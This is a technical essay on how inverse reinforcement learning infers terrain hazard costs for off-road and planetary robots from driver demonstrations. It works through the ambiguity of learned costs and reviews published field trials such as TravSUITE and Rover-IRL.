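Each comparison between the driver's route and an alternative is a linear inequality. Let the driver's route contain mᵢ cells of terrain type i, let the alternative contain aᵢ, and let each cell of that type cost cᵢ. Then

Σ (aᵢ − mᵢ) cᵢ ≥ 0

What this reveals about one hazard, with the other costs known, depends on where the hazard lies:

- if the alternative contains more of it, the driver avoided it and the inequality gives a lower bound;
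- if the driver's route contains more of it, the driver accepted it and the inequality gives an upper bound;
- if both contain the same amount, including none, its cost cancels out.

The lower bound may be uninformative. Suppose a single rock lies in a far corner of the field, and a route through it would cross 40 ordinary cells plus the rock. The driver's 16-cell route then gives 16 ≤ 40 + h, which is true for any positive h. Avoiding a hazard is evidence of its cost only when the route through it would have had a lower total cost than the chosen route if the hazard had cost no more than ordinary ground.

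The imbalance between the two kinds of bound can be large in practice. Silver and colleagues estimate that Crusher's 3 km of demonstrations supplied hundreds of thousands of examples of places to drive and millions more of places that the driver avoided. For terrain found only in the avoided places, the examples push the cost up but set no upper limit on it.

Adding demonstrations narrows the choice of cost function, as Silver and colleagues confirmed in a simulation. They invented a cost function, used it to generate routes between random points in one environment, and trained on growing numbers of these routes. Performance on further routes kept improving, but by less and less, because the constraints from new routes partly repeated those from old ones. The test routes came from the same environment as the training routes, so good scores do not show that the learned cost of every hazard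 was right. If every route in that environment avoids a hazard, its learned cost could be almost any sufficiently high value without affecting the result.

Silver and colleagues also draw three scenes that show when the exact costs matter. In a scene with only clear obstacles and open ground, a wide range of cost functions leads to nearly the same route. With bushes in the scene, several different routes can be the best one, depending on how much a bush costs compared with open ground. Adding grass makes still more routes possible. The scenes are illustrations, not experimental results, but the arithmetic above explains them. If there is a short way round an obstacle, the best route is the same whether the obstacle costs 50 or 5,000, so either number works for a robot that only meets such scenes. But a cost that doesn't affect the route can't be inferred from a recording of it, so training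 on simple scenes teaches little that would help in complicated ones.

### Trips that nobody recorded

Some of the strongest evidence about hazards is missing from the data. If the only route to a goal crosses a boulder field, a sensible driver turns back or doesn't set out, so there is no successful drive to record.

Data preparation can make this omission complete. Triest and colleagues cut about four hours of expert driving into 50 m segments and treat the end of each segment as its goal. Every goal in the training set is therefore a place the driver reached, so a goal the driver gave up on cannot appear. Neither can a 200 m detour, because it is longer than any segment. Viswanath and colleagues likewise take their start and goal points from GPS traces, after filtering out stationary stretches. If a driver paused for a long time at the edge of a gully and then changed plans, this filter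 would remove the pause, which is the most informative part of the episode.

Recording refusals could raise the lower bound on h but would still not give an upper bound. Suppose reaching the goal is worth as much to the driver as saving 100 cells of driving, and the driver stays at home because the only route is the direct one over the rock. Then 8 + 2h is at least 100, so h is at least 46. This is a much better lower bound than 4, but it requires knowing what the trip was worth.

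Demonstrations can never put an upper bound on the cost of a lethal hazard, one that the vehicle cannot cross without serious damage. Such a bound requires someone to cross the hazard by choice, which never happens in a successful demonstration. Demonstrations could bound the cost of a merely unpleasant hazard, but they may never do so, because careful drivers avoid it anyway. Zhu and colleagues wanted demonstrations of vehicles crossing ditches and had to draw the routes themselves.

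### Forbidding the hazard instead of pricing it

It may be better to treat a hazard as off limits than to give it a cost. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) do this in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, where they try to find out which places are off limits. They assume that the learner already knows what the driver is minimising, such as the length of the path. If a safe, optimal driver did not take an available lower-cost route, that route must break a rule that the learner does not know. In the rock example, the direct route is 10 cells long and the driver drove 16, so at least one of those 10 cells must be off limits. Other drives that cross some of the 10 cells safely narrow down which are off limits.

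This argument requires knowing the cost in advance. Chou and colleagues point out that a learner that represents the rule as a penalty inside an unknown cost function cannot distinguish a driver who swerved to avoid the penalty from one who swerved to reduce ordinary costs.

Even when the cost is known, demonstrations may not fully determine the forbidden area. Chou and colleagues test their method on a 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area. There are initially 2²⁵ possible forbidden areas, or about 34 million. Four demonstrations reduce these to 256 if the learner only marks the cells the driver crossed as safe, and to 3 if it also uses the shorter routes the driver did not take. Further demonstrations cannot separate the last three, because two cells remain in doubt and no demonstration has a shorter alternative that passes through only one of them.

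They also prove that, in general, the learner can be certain only about forbidden ground within Δx of the edge of the forbidden area, where Δx is the farthest the vehicle can move in one step. For example, a driver who skirts a lake provides evidence about the shore but no separate evidence about the middle, because any route through the middle would have to cross the shore first. This limit hardly matters for a lake, since a vehicle can enter it only from the edge.

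The recordings don't determine h, so this method assumes that any hazard a driver avoids at a cost is forbidden, which amounts to making h infinite. For rock, an infinite cost fits the recordings, but so does a cost of 5. For bushes, the 12-cell detour implies that they are forbidden, yet the same driver went through them when the detour would have been 16 cells long. No rule about bushes as a type of terrain fits both routes. Chou and colleagues allow for imperfect drivers, whose routes may cost up to some fixed percentage more than necessary. Setting that percentage at 20 removes the contradiction, but only because the 12-cell detour is then no evidence about bushes. The method is suited to locating hazards that everyone already agrees are prohibitive.

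### Who decides how much terrain a metre is worth?

The relative hazard cost determines how much farther a planner will travel to avoid bad ground on the way to its goal. Recent systems learn terrain costs from demonstrations, but their engineers still set part of this trade-off by hand.

In TravSUITE, the system that Triest and colleagues built, the planner scores a short trajectory by summing the costmap values along it and adding K₂ times the distance from the end of the trajectory to the goal. They describe K₂ as a coefficient that balances the two terms and set it to 5.0. They also restrict the learned cost of a cell to between 0 and 5.

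The value of K₂ would be harmless if the range of costs were not fixed. The network learns its costs with K₂ already in place, so doubling K₂ would double the costs it needs to learn, which is only a change of units. The fixed range prevents this adjustment. Each trajectory point on the worst terrain the map can represent adds 5 to the total, the same as finishing one unit of distance farther from the goal. This ceiling comes from the settings, since drivers who never crossed that terrain could not have supplied it.

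In *CRESTE*, Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025) set the balance between terrain cost and distance to the goal after learning. Their small robot drives through parks, shopping areas and residential streets. At each moment it compares 31 possible arcs, using each arc's learned terrain cost and the distance from its end to the next local goal. The researchers compute the terrain costs by inverting the learned reward map and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1. They then weight the goal distance one tenth as heavily as the terrain cost, because they found that this worked well.

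This kind of rescaling does not preserve h, as the earlier example with terrain costs of 1 and 4.5 showed. If the software rescales each map separately, the worst ground in view always gets a cost of 1, whether it is a kerb or a wall. Zhang and colleagues list the manual tuning as a limitation of their system. They also note that the weight should change over time when the robot's position and goal are uncertain, although they keep it constant.

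Results from Viswanath and colleagues suggest how much such choices can change the costs. Their network gives each cell a traversability score between 0 and 1, and the cell's cost is 1 minus that score. During training, they pull the score towards 1 on mapped roads and trails and towards 0.75 on ground that vehicles have driven. They describe these targets as relative anchors and do not claim that the scores are calibrated. They tested the map on 73 pairs of routes. Each pair had the same endpoints and included one route that many vehicles had used and one that few had.

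When trained without the two targets, on the GPS traces, slope, height and surface reflectance, the network gave average scores of 0.905 for the popular routes and 0.781 for the others. A cell on a little-used route therefore had about 2.3 times the cost of one on a popular route. Adding the targets changed the scores to 0.980 and 0.780 and raised the ratio to 11, although the GPS traces were the same. The trail map added some real information, but the traces provide no evidence for a cost ratio of 11 over one of 2.3.

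### Would any large cost do?

For a lethal hazard, the exact value of h matters little as long as it is large. A sensible route visits no cell twice, so on a map of 10,000 cells, any h above 10,000 makes the planner take any available detour over ordinary ground rather than cross the hazard, and raising h to a million does not change the route.

However, even a large cost does not prohibit a route. When the only way to the goal leads over the rock, a planner with a finite h will return that route, however large h is. To prevent this, the engineer has to exclude lethal cells from the search and allow the planner to report that it has found no route. Chou and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, for which avoiding collisions must be a strict constraint and not just a term in the cost function.

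The exact value of h also matters again when perception is imperfect. Suppose the sensors leave a 5% chance that a patch of grass hides a rock, and the planner uses the average cost, 0.95 + 0.05h. The patch costs 1.2 if h is 5, about 6 if h is 100, and about 500 if h is 10,000. With the last value, the robot would drive hundreds of cells out of its way to avoid a patch that is 95% likely to be grass. That might be justified if the rock would destroy an expensive vehicle, but it would be absurd if the rock would only scratch the paint. Knowing that h is large is therefore not enough, and someone has to decide how much extra driving it is worth to avoid a 5% risk.

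A very large cost is wrong for hazards that the vehicle can survive, such as many ditches and most dense brush. If a ditch's true cost is 5 and the planner uses 100, the robot takes an unnecessary 60-cell detour. If the ditch runs across the whole valley and the engineer has forbidden crossing it, the robot cannot reach the goal. The engineer cannot tell from the recordings whether the vehicle could survive a hazard, because a careful driver goes around both kinds.

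Field tests show this excess caution on a modest scale. Viswanath and colleagues report that their costmap is too conservative where grass turns into brush and along the edges of drainage channels. They link this to their training data, which lack explicit examples of "traversable but unusual" ground. On one route the robot drove 220 m where a human operator had driven 195 m, and it sometimes went around lightly wooded corridors that a person would have cut through. The 25 m difference overstates the costmap's effect, because Viswanath and colleagues attribute most of the extra distance in their trials to errors in following the planned path.

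Triest and colleagues found that a single level of caution did not suit their whole course. Their network predicts a range of possible costs for each cell. The planner can use the average of that range or the more pessimistic conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only a chosen worst fraction of the possible costs. The software raises the level of caution in small steps when the vehicle exceeds 5 m/s and lowers it when the speed drops below 2 m/s. In the field trial, the most cautious setting, 0.8, was adequate for most of the course, but the vehicle needed settings between 0.2 and 0.5 to keep moving in a few places with denser vegetation. It might have stopped in front of plants it could drive through if the engineers had fixed the costs at their most pessimistic values.

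## What cost does the algorithm choose when the demonstrations do not decide?

In the rock example, the driver's detour is compatible with every relative hazard cost h of 4 or more. Planning requires a single value, so every learning algorithm returns one. Three methods return the following values for this single recording under different settings.

| Method | Setting | h | Route when the way round is 60 cells |
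|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | margin of 2 | 5 | over the rock |
| Maximum margin | margin of 10 | 9 | over the rock |
| Maximum margin | margin of 2, ordinary ground free to fall to 0.01 | 104 | detour |
| LEARCH | step size 0.1 | 4.1 | over the rock |
| LEARCH | step size 0.6 | 11 | over the rock |
| LEARCH | rock starts at 50 | 50 | detour |
| Maximum entropy | penalty of 0.1 | 4.6 | over the rock |
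| Maximum entropy | no penalty, 10,000 rounds | 8.1 | over the rock |

None of these settings has anything to do with rock.

### The size of the margin

Maximum margin planning requires the driver's route to win by a margin, and returns the smallest weights that achieve this. With ordinary ground fixed at 1 and a margin of 2, the requirement is

16 ≤ 8 + 2h − 2, so h ≥ 5

and the algorithm returns 5. If the margin instead counts the cells that the driver did not visit, and the two routes share no cells, it is 10 and h is 9.

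Ratliff and colleagues want small weights for a technical reason. If the detour has a lower cost than the alternative by any amount, multiplying every weight by a large enough number makes the difference as large as you like, so a margin is meaningful only if the weights are limited. That is a good reason to limit them, but it isn't evidence that rock has a low cost. Silver and colleagues describe the result as the simplest function that meets the constraints, and expect the simplicity to help on new terrain. But Lazzati and Metelli class margin maximisation as a heuristic whose justification lies mainly in imitation.

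In the full method, the weight of ordinary ground is also free rather than fixed at 1. Because the algorithm prefers smaller weights, it lowers this one to the minimum cost that the engineers allow. With a minimum of 0.1 and a margin of 2, ordinary ground costs 0.1 and rock costs 1.4, a ratio of 14. Lowering the minimum to 0.01 raises the ratio to 104, and the robot then drives 60 cells to avoid the rock. Engineers set this minimum to keep costs positive, and probably never think of it as affecting how costly hazards are relative to ordinary ground.

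The result also depends on how heavily the algorithm penalizes margin violations. With the cost of ordinary ground back at 1, the algorithm returns 5 only if the penalty strength λ is 0.4 or less. At λ = 1 it returns 2, which is outside the compatible set, and the planner drives over the rock that the driver avoided.

### When the updates stop

LEARCH's corrections cancel once the planned route matches the driver's, and the costs then stop changing. In the rock example, each round multiplies h by exp(2η), where η is the step size, so the final h is the first value above 4. With a step size of 0.1, h starts at 1 and reaches its final value of 4.1 after seven rounds. With a step size of 0.6, it goes from 1 to 3.3 to 11 and stops there.

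The starting costs matter for the same reason. If an engineer sets the starting cost of rock to 50, the planner takes the detour in the first round, so the algorithm makes no correction and returns 50.

LEARCH has no explicit penalty on large costs. Ratliff and colleagues argue that a penalty is unnecessary because the number of rounds limits how complicated the cost function can become, so stopping early has much the same effect.

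### A probability that never reaches one

If the detour and the direct route are the only options, the maximum-entropy model gives the detour a probability of

P(detour) = exp(−16) / [exp(−16) + exp(−(8 + 2h))] = 1 / (1 + exp(8 − 2h))

This probability is 0.5 at h = 4, 0.88 at h = 5 and 0.9997 at h = 8, and it keeps rising as h increases. Because the driver took the detour every time, any increase in h makes the recording more probable, so no finite value of h is best.

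Statisticians know this problem from logistic regression, which uses the same formula to predict yes-or-no outcomes. If some measurement perfectly separates the yeses from the noes, its coefficient has no finite best value either, and the software reports whatever value it had reached when it stopped. A driver who never crosses rock produces the same perfect separation. If the driver crossed rock in one of twenty drives, the best-fitting h would be finite, at 5.5.

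Without a crossing, the stopping time or a penalty determines the value of h. In theory h rises without limit, but it rises so slowly that it stays low in practice. Starting from h = 1 with a step size of 0.1, h reaches 5.7 after 100 rounds, 7.0 after 1,000 and 8.1 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in rounds adds only about 1.15, so h would take around 3 × 10¹⁹ rounds to reach 26, where the robot would start to avoid the rock on the new map.

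A penalty of (λ/2)h² on the log-probability gives a finite h, 4.6 for λ = 0.1 and 5.8 for λ = 0.01. If the algorithm sums log-probabilities over recordings, ten copies of the same drive have the same effect as dividing λ by ten. Repeating the drive therefore raises h, but by how much still depends on λ.

The lack of a finite best value causes visible trouble where costs can grow quickly. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) proposes a maximum-entropy method and compares it with an older one that stops when a temperature setting passes a threshold, whether or not the weights have settled. The older method drove the weights far higher than the task needed. In a simulation with four obstacles, a point mass that started behind them never reached its goal, because the cost of being near an obstacle far outweighed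 the cost of being far from the goal. A simulated robot arm did not move unless the researchers capped every weight at 1. The proposed method avoids such large weights by penalising large changes and accepting a change only if it brings the planned route closer to the demonstration. This seems sensible, but it is still a rule about when to stop.

### What careless driving does to the answer

So far the driver has driven perfectly. Suppose instead that the driver clips the edge of the rock, so that the recorded route has 15 ordinary cells and 1 rock cell, where a clean detour has 16 ordinary cells. Comparing the recording with the direct route gives

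15 + h ≤ 8 + 2h, so h ≥ 7

and comparing it with the clean detour gives

15 + h ≤ 16, so h ≤ 1

No value of h satisfies both. If h is below 4, the planner takes the direct route, which has more rock than the recording, so a simple learning loop raises h. If h is above 4, the planner takes the clean detour, which has less rock than the recording, so the loop lowers h. As a result, h hovers around 4, the lowest value that a clean recording would have allowed.

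The Crusher routes that ran too close to trees kept the learned cost of trees low in much the same way, until Silver and colleagues let the algorithm shift those routes within a corridor. Narrow corridors improved the match on held-out routes, but wide ones made it worse again because they removed real choices along with the errors.

Overlong routes instead lower the cost of grass, which raises h if the hazard's cost stays the same. An engineer therefore can't correct for careless driving by adding a fixed allowance to every hazard.

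Human error seems to be the cause. Silver and colleagues correct for overlong routes by giving the "raise" and "lower" marks equal total weight. This helped significantly when they trained on routes that people had drawn, but made little difference on routes that a planner had generated from a known cost function.

Some apparent errors in a demonstration occur because the driver discovers something unexpected. For example, a driver heads straight for the goal, finds a dead end, and turns round. The early part of the recording then looks like a deliberate choice of the longer route. Silver and colleagues remove moments that fit badly even under a more flexible cost function than the one they intend to use. Removing about 10% of one drive improved the fit to the rest of that drive and, slightly, to held-out drives.

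### Terrain that the algorithm rarely saw

LEARCH uses a regression to extend its corrections to terrain that neither route crossed. The cost of a rare type of terrain therefore depends heavily on the kind of curve the regression fits.

Suppose perception reports only height, which is 0 for ordinary ground and 30 cm for rock. The regression has two kinds of mark to fit, −1 at height 0 and +1 at 30 cm. A straight line passes through both, and so does a step that jumps from −1 to +1 at 15 cm. After two rounds with a step size of 0.5, the costs relative to ordinary ground are:

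| Terrain | Height | Straight line | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary ground | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| rock | 30 cm | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| boulder | 60 cm | 55 | 7.4 |
| hole | −30 cm | 0.14 | 1 |

The recording contains no boulders or holes. Both curves reproduce the driver's detour and assign exactly the same cost to rock, but one assigns a boulder seven times the cost that the other does. The straight line also assigns a hole a much lower cost than flat ground, so the planner would detour to drive into one.

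Neural networks fill the gaps in the same way, but with a curve that is harder to predict. A network computes the cost of all terrain from shared weights, so a correction for grass also changes the cost of terrain that looks nothing like grass. If rocks are rare in the training data, their cost may be largely a side effect of corrections to common terrain. Ratliff and colleagues typically trained several small networks on the same corrections and averaged them to reduce the variation between fits. Averaging does not remove extrapolation errors that all the networks share.

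Even the choice of units can decide what counts as a hazard. Ratliff and colleagues warn that, when a method prefers small weights, a feature with ten times the range of another will probably dominate. Let the rock be both 30 cm high and dark, with darkness measured from 0 to 1, and suppose it must cost 5 where ordinary ground costs 1. If the software records height in centimetres, the smallest weights put almost all of the extra cost on height, and a flat, dark patch such as a shadow costs 1.004. If it records height in metres, most of the extra cost goes on darkness, and the same shadow costs 4.7. (Their version of LEARCH with a linear regression doesn't have this sensitivity.)

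The form of the cost function also limits how much costs can differ. In one test, Ratliff and colleagues gave two algorithms the same example routes and, as features, only blurred greyscale satellite images. The best weighted sum of these features varied so little that the planner took the shortest path. The exponential of a weighted sum allowed much larger differences, and the planner then followed the expert's behaviour well on ground held back from training.

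### Averaging the compatible set

When several rewards are compatible with the demonstrations, the algorithm has to select one, and it might be better to make that choice deliberately. Lazzati and Metelli point out that many methods take any compatible reward and rely on it being the right one, which they regard as too optimistic. Planning for the worst compatible reward can be too cautious. They propose using the average of the compatible set, which they call the reward centroid.

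Averaging the cost functions is justified because planning once with the average gives the smallest expected loss over the set. The cost of a route is a sum, so its average cost under many cost functions equals its cost under the average function.

However, the set h ≥ 4 has no finite average, so the result depends on where the engineer caps h. The average is 7 with a cap of 10 and 52 with a cap of 100. On the map with the 60-cell detour, the cap also determines the route, because the robot crosses the rock if the cap is below 48 and goes around it if the cap is higher.

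Spreading the weight evenly below the cap isn't neutral either. If h is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the detour is the better route for 96% of the values before any demonstrations are observed. Lazzati and Metelli prove that uniform weights on rewards can favour some policies over others. They instead limit the value of each state and the disadvantage of each alternative action, and within those limits every deterministic policy gets an equal share of the reward functions.

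For an optimal expert, the average is then 1 (after rescaling) for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for every other action there. In states that never appear in the recordings, the algorithm gives every action the same reward, one divided by the number of actions. For an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model, the reward of an action is the logarithm of its probability.

If the assumed model of the expert is right, the best policy under this average is also optimal under the expert's true reward in the environment where the demonstrations took place. In a new environment, the guarantee covers only the average loss over the chosen set, and the loss under the true reward could be much larger. Lazzati and Metelli also calculate how many recordings are enough to find the average exactly. If the expert visits 100 states and the rarest appears in one recording out of ten, about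 76 sufficiently long recordings give 95% confidence of finding the average, but the true cost of rock may still be far from it.

A more basic limitation for an off-road robot is that the method attaches rewards to a finite list of states, not to terrain features. On a grid with four moves, every move from an unvisited cell gets 0.25, whether the cell holds rock or grass, and the list doesn't include rocks in other fields. In simulations on a 10 by 10 grid with reversed controls, the resulting policies mostly tried to replay the expert's actions. That is reasonable for a method with no other information, but it doesn't assign a cost to anything.

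### Assuming that the reward is simple

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, choose among rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well by looking for structure. They study rewards that can change over time, as when an agent explores, gets thirsty and heads for water. Allowing the reward to change makes the ambiguity worse because it then arises at every time step.

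The first rule picks a reward that changes as few times as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour in it. This provably finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. More than one constant reward may fit an interval, and the algorithm takes any one that does.

It also needs a lot of data. On a 5 by 5 grid with five true changes, the algorithm found all five from 8 million trajectories, but only 3.5 on average from 1 million and 1.1 from 200,000. With little data, almost any behaviour is consistent with a reward that hardly changes, so the rule tends to choose a reward with too few changes.

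The second rule is to choose a reward built from as few features as possible. Finding the true minimum is hard in general, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the nuclear norm, a standard substitute that is much easier to compute but doesn't always give the minimum. In their test, this recovered the two features behind the true reward, one for home and one for water. The learned reward then led to nearly optimal behaviour on two altered grids, and did better than both of the older methods they tried. But they had built the true reward from exactly two features, so the result shows that the assumption helps when it is true. They also supplied the expert's exact policy for the transfer test.

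Unlike the other rules, a structural assumption can put an upper limit on h. Earlier drives around and through bushes put the cost of a bush cell between 2 and 4. Suppose bushes are 20 cm high, rocks are 30 cm high, and extra cost is proportional only to height. A bush costs at most 3 more than ordinary ground, so a rock costs at most 4.5 more, and h lies between 4 and 5.5. This range is narrow enough for the robot to decide to cross the rock on the new map. But the upper limit comes entirely from the assumption that only height matters, which is doubtful because bushes bend and rocks don't. No recording of a driver avoiding rock could have shown that assumption to be false.

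A driver for whom rock costs 5 and one for whom it costs 100 produce identical recordings, so any rule that uses only the recording must return the same h for both. On the map with the 60-cell detour, the robot will then choose the wrong route for one of them.

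## What goes wrong on terrain that the demonstrations did not cover?

Suppose the robot reaches the new map, drives over the rock instead of taking the 60-cell way round, and breaks an axle. The accident alone doesn't show that the robot had learned the wrong cost, because at least three different faults could have led to it:

- Unseen hazard: the training drives contained no rock, so the regression estimated its cost from other terrain.
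- Short detours: the training drives contained rock, but the longest way round was 16 cells. Any h of 4 or more fitted, and the algorithm returned 5.
- Hidden hazard: the learned cost of rock was 100, but tall grass hid the rock from the sensors, so the costmap showed ordinary ground.

Unseen hazards and short detours are failures of identifiability. When a hazard is missing from the demonstrations, h appears in none of the inequalities, so the data don't give even a lower bound on it. Short detours give a lower bound, but it is too low to settle the choice on the new map. A hidden hazard is a failure of perception, because the cost function was right but the software never applied it to the rock.

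An engineer can often tell a wrong cost from a hazard that perception missed by marking the rock on the map by hand and rerunning the planner with the same cost function. If the route now avoids the rock, perception was at fault. If the route still crosses it, the cost is too low, and the engineer can search the training drives for rock to find out why.

The distinction is harder to draw when perception gives two objects the same description. If a traffic cone and a tall weed have identical feature vectors, every cost function gives them the same cost, so demonstrations of driving through weeds also lower the learned cost of cones. Perception errors can also make safe terrain look hazardous. Triest and colleagues show a trail that runs under low branches. A network using a flattened map marked the trail as an obstacle, while one using a three-dimensional map gave it a low cost.

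The remedy depends on which fault occurred. A better camera would not help with short detours, and adding longer detours to the training data would not reveal a rock behind tall grass.

### The TravSUITE trial

Triest and colleagues collected about four hours of expert driving at two sites and in all four seasons, using a full-size off-road vehicle with a laser scanner and a camera. About 80% of the data came from the main site. They divided that site by GPS region, trained on roughly 60% of it, and tested on the rest and on all the data from the second site. The network therefore learned its costs from only about half of the driving.

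Much of the system deals with gaps in the map. After a drive, the software merges all the sensor readings into a fuller map. The network learns, without human labels, to predict this fuller map from what the vehicle had sensed up to a given moment. The researchers call this inpainting.

The field trial took place at the main site in winter, on a snow-covered course of about 1.4 km. The waypoints forced the vehicle on and off the trail, past vegetation and man-made obstacles. A safety operator took over only if a collision looked imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress, and then drove it past the obstacle and handed back control. The trial compared four variants:

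- plain: the full network, with inpainting and learned costs;
- risk-averse: the same network, with costs raised by the adjustable CVaR setting described earlier;
- formula: a cost formula that engineers designed by hand for an older system, TerrainNet, with its coefficients tuned by IRL and applied to the inpainted map;
- no inpainting: a smaller network that learns costs directly from the incomplete map.

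The table also gives each network's score from an earlier offline test. The route mismatch is roughly the average distance between the route planned with the learned costs and the route the expert drove, so lower is better. Interventions include collisions.

| Variant | Mismatch, main site | Mismatch, second site | Collisions | Interventions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.39 | 1.40 | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
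| Risk-averse | not given | not given | 0 | 1 | 4.49 m/s |
| Formula | 1.46 | 1.40 | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| No inpainting | 1.52 | 1.50 | 1 | 4 | 4.33 m/s |

These counts are too small to rank the variants, since one more or one fewer incident would change the order. The individual incidents are more informative than the totals. Triest and colleagues report that inpainting and risk estimation reduced navigation errors by 80%. In the table, interventions fell from 4 to 1, a 75% reduction, and the 80% figure seems to come from counting one collision twice.

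The training drives contained no traffic cones. On the course, cones stood in the trail, and the vehicle had to leave the trail to get round them. The plain version planned a route straight through. The detour was short, through the grass beside the trail, so even a modest cost on the cones would probably have been enough to avoid them, but the network's estimate was lower still. A cone would hardly damage a full-size off-road vehicle. Its cost comes mostly from what people mean by putting it there, and a driver who never meets a cone cannot demonstrate that.

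The formula version failed at the same cones for a different reason. Triest and colleagues attribute its error to the map, because the inpainting represented the cones poorly. The resulting costs for the cones barely differed from those for the tall vegetation nearby.

The risk-averse version gave the cones a high enough cost that it drove around them through the grass. Both versions used the same network, but its cost estimates for the cones were uncertain, so the risk-averse setting raised them. This worked here, but a network may also assign a wrong cost with high confidence to an object that was not in its training data. Triest and colleagues call their uncertainty estimate rudimentary and suggest that a more principled one may do better on unfamiliar terrain.

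The version without inpainting got stuck because information was missing from its map. The next waypoint lay about 150 m to the vehicle's left, beyond vegetation that was outside the camera's view. The network gave this area a low cost, so the planner sent the vehicle into it, and the vehicle reached a dead end. The versions with inpainting predicted that the unseen area probably had a high cost and took a longer route along the trail.

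Triest and colleagues attribute this failure to the map rather than the cost learning. The field comparison doesn't prove this, because the network without inpainting was also smaller, but an offline comparison supports their explanation. They trained the full-size network on the same demonstrations with and without inpainting, in which the network learns to complete the map. Inpainting reduced the mismatch from 1.77 to 1.39 at the main site and from 1.54 to 1.40 at the second.

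A gap in the map can still affect the learned costs. The planner needs a cost for ground that the sensors haven't reached, and Silver and colleagues set it with a separate rule, which can be as simple as a constant. LEARCH then learns costs that reproduce the driver's behaviour when combined with that rule. If the driver knew what lay ahead and the rule gave that ground a cost that didn't fit, LEARCH has more trouble matching the driver's route.

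Triest and colleagues don't trace any of the interventions to short detours, but they did not design their trial to find such a fault. Testing for it would require placing the same log across the trail several times, making the detour longer each time, and recording the detour length at which the vehicle starts to drive over the log. A human driver would face the same choices for comparison.

### Why wrong costs can score well

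The usual offline test plans a route for each drive held out from training and measures the planned route's distance from the expert's. But the same careful drivers produced both the training drives and the held-out drives, and they avoided hazards in both, so in the example field rock costs of 5 and 100 both give a mismatch of 0.

Adding an informative drive to the test may not help much, because the score is an average. Suppose that 99 of 100 held-out drives have short detours and one has the 60-cell detour, and that the wrong route on that drive gives a mismatch of 10. A rock cost of 5 then raises the average by only 0.1. Ordinary design choices in TravSUITE have effects of a similar size, such as switching from a three-dimensional map to a flattened one, which raised the mismatch at the main site by 0.05. An engineer comparing averages would have no reason to suspect that one of the differences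 came from a route that would break an axle.

The distance between two routes also doesn't depend on what lies along them. Suppose that, on a 50 m segment, the expert steers around a cone, moving up to 2 m to the side over a 10 m stretch, while the planner drives straight through it. The average distance between the routes is about 0.2 m, which is better than the average score of any TravSUITE variant, whether the published scores are in metres or in map cells of 0.4 m.

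In TravSUITE's own results, the offline scores were a poor guide to collisions. Of the three networks in the field trial, the plain version's had the lowest mismatch at the main site, yet the plain version had the most collisions. At the second site, its score and the formula's differed by only 0.002. The risk-averse version used the same network as the plain one, so no one could have predicted from the network's offline score that only one of them would avoid the cones. The scores were still somewhat informative, since the version without inpainting had the worst scores at both sites and also needed the most interventions.

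Silver and colleagues use a second measure, the cost ratio, which divides the cost of the expert's route by the cost of the planned route. A ratio close to 1 means that the expert's route is nearly optimal under the learned costs. The ratio does not penalise a planner for choosing a different route of almost equal cost. But it depends on the learned costs, so in the example field it is exactly 1 for every h of 4 or more.

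A small error can be hard to interpret. In *Trailblazer*, Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce off-road costmaps from 4,000 simulated examples, then retrained it on public GPS tracks. The simulation-trained model had a loss of 0.0213 on a separate test set. This loss is the average difference between the cells that the planner searched and the cells on the true path, and it stays low because most cells on a map belong to neither. For example, on a map of 100 by 100 cells, two routes of 100 cells each with no cell in common would have a loss of only 0.02, because they differ in 200 of 10,000 cells. The researchers also describe the system's performance at sites in North Carolina as robust, but they give no counts of failures or interventions. For their later map, however, Viswanath and colleagues report about 85% fewer interventions than the local planner needed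 alone.

### Tests on Mars and on public roads

Mars rovers would benefit from cost functions that transfer to new terrain, since nobody can drive a demonstration there by hand. In *Rover-IRL* (2019), Pflueger, Agha and Sukhatme learned a reward function from satellite images of Jezero crater. They used 9,010 square tiles, each 64 m wide and paired with an example path from a planning tool whose rules expert rover drivers had written. On the roughly 10% of tiles held out for testing, the learned reward led to the same step as the example path about 75% of the time.

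Pflueger and colleagues warn that this percentage is hard to interpret, because two nearly identical paths can differ in many individual steps. On one of their test maps, the planned path follows the example at first and then crosses a region that the example avoided. On another, the example is a straight line, probably because the terrain labels it was based on were too coarse, and the planned path steers around a group of rocks. Both differences lower the score, although the second planned path may well be safer than the example.

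Some hazards are also too small to see in satellite images, including the rocks that have damaged the Curiosity rover's wheels. Pflueger and colleagues suggest that a network might learn to associate such rocks with visible patterns in the terrain. If it can't, demonstrations on satellite maps will not teach it where the rocks are, however carefully the experts avoid them.

*DROID*, a 2023 study by Jayanthi, Chen and colleagues, used paths that 37 human planners had designed for the Curiosity rover. The researchers trained on data from 117 Martian days and tested on 37 others, one for each planner. To see whether the learned reward would transfer, they used it to train a new policy and ran that policy on the unseen terrain, using maps of 64 by 64 cells. The policy finished an average of 0.43 from the goal, compared with 0.68 for the next best method. The largest gap between its path and the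 human one averaged 8.2, compared with 8.8 for the next best.

The policy was much better at reaching the goal than at following the human route. This is expected if every demonstration shows that the goal is desirable but only a few of the planner's preferences about terrain. A policy that Jayanthi and colleagues learned directly from the demonstrations stayed closer to the human routes, and its largest gap averaged 6.1. None of these distances shows whether the path crossed ground a human planner would have considered dangerous.

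On public roads, researchers have far more demonstrations. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained a maximum-entropy scoring function on 1,360 hours of expert driving, about 340 times TravSUITE's four hours. Even so, it does not rely on the learned score for safety. Its planner first simulates many sequences of actions and keeps a set of promising ones, then uses the learned score to pick the most human-like of these, for example a gradual slowdown over an abrupt one.

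Safety-critical situations are rare on the road and therefore rare in the data. DriveIRL generated candidate trajectories with a simple rule and used a learned score to choose among them. It drove comfortably in Las Vegas, but the safety driver had to take over several times. Adding a rule-based filter that removes trajectories likely to cause a collision made this kind of system substantially safer.

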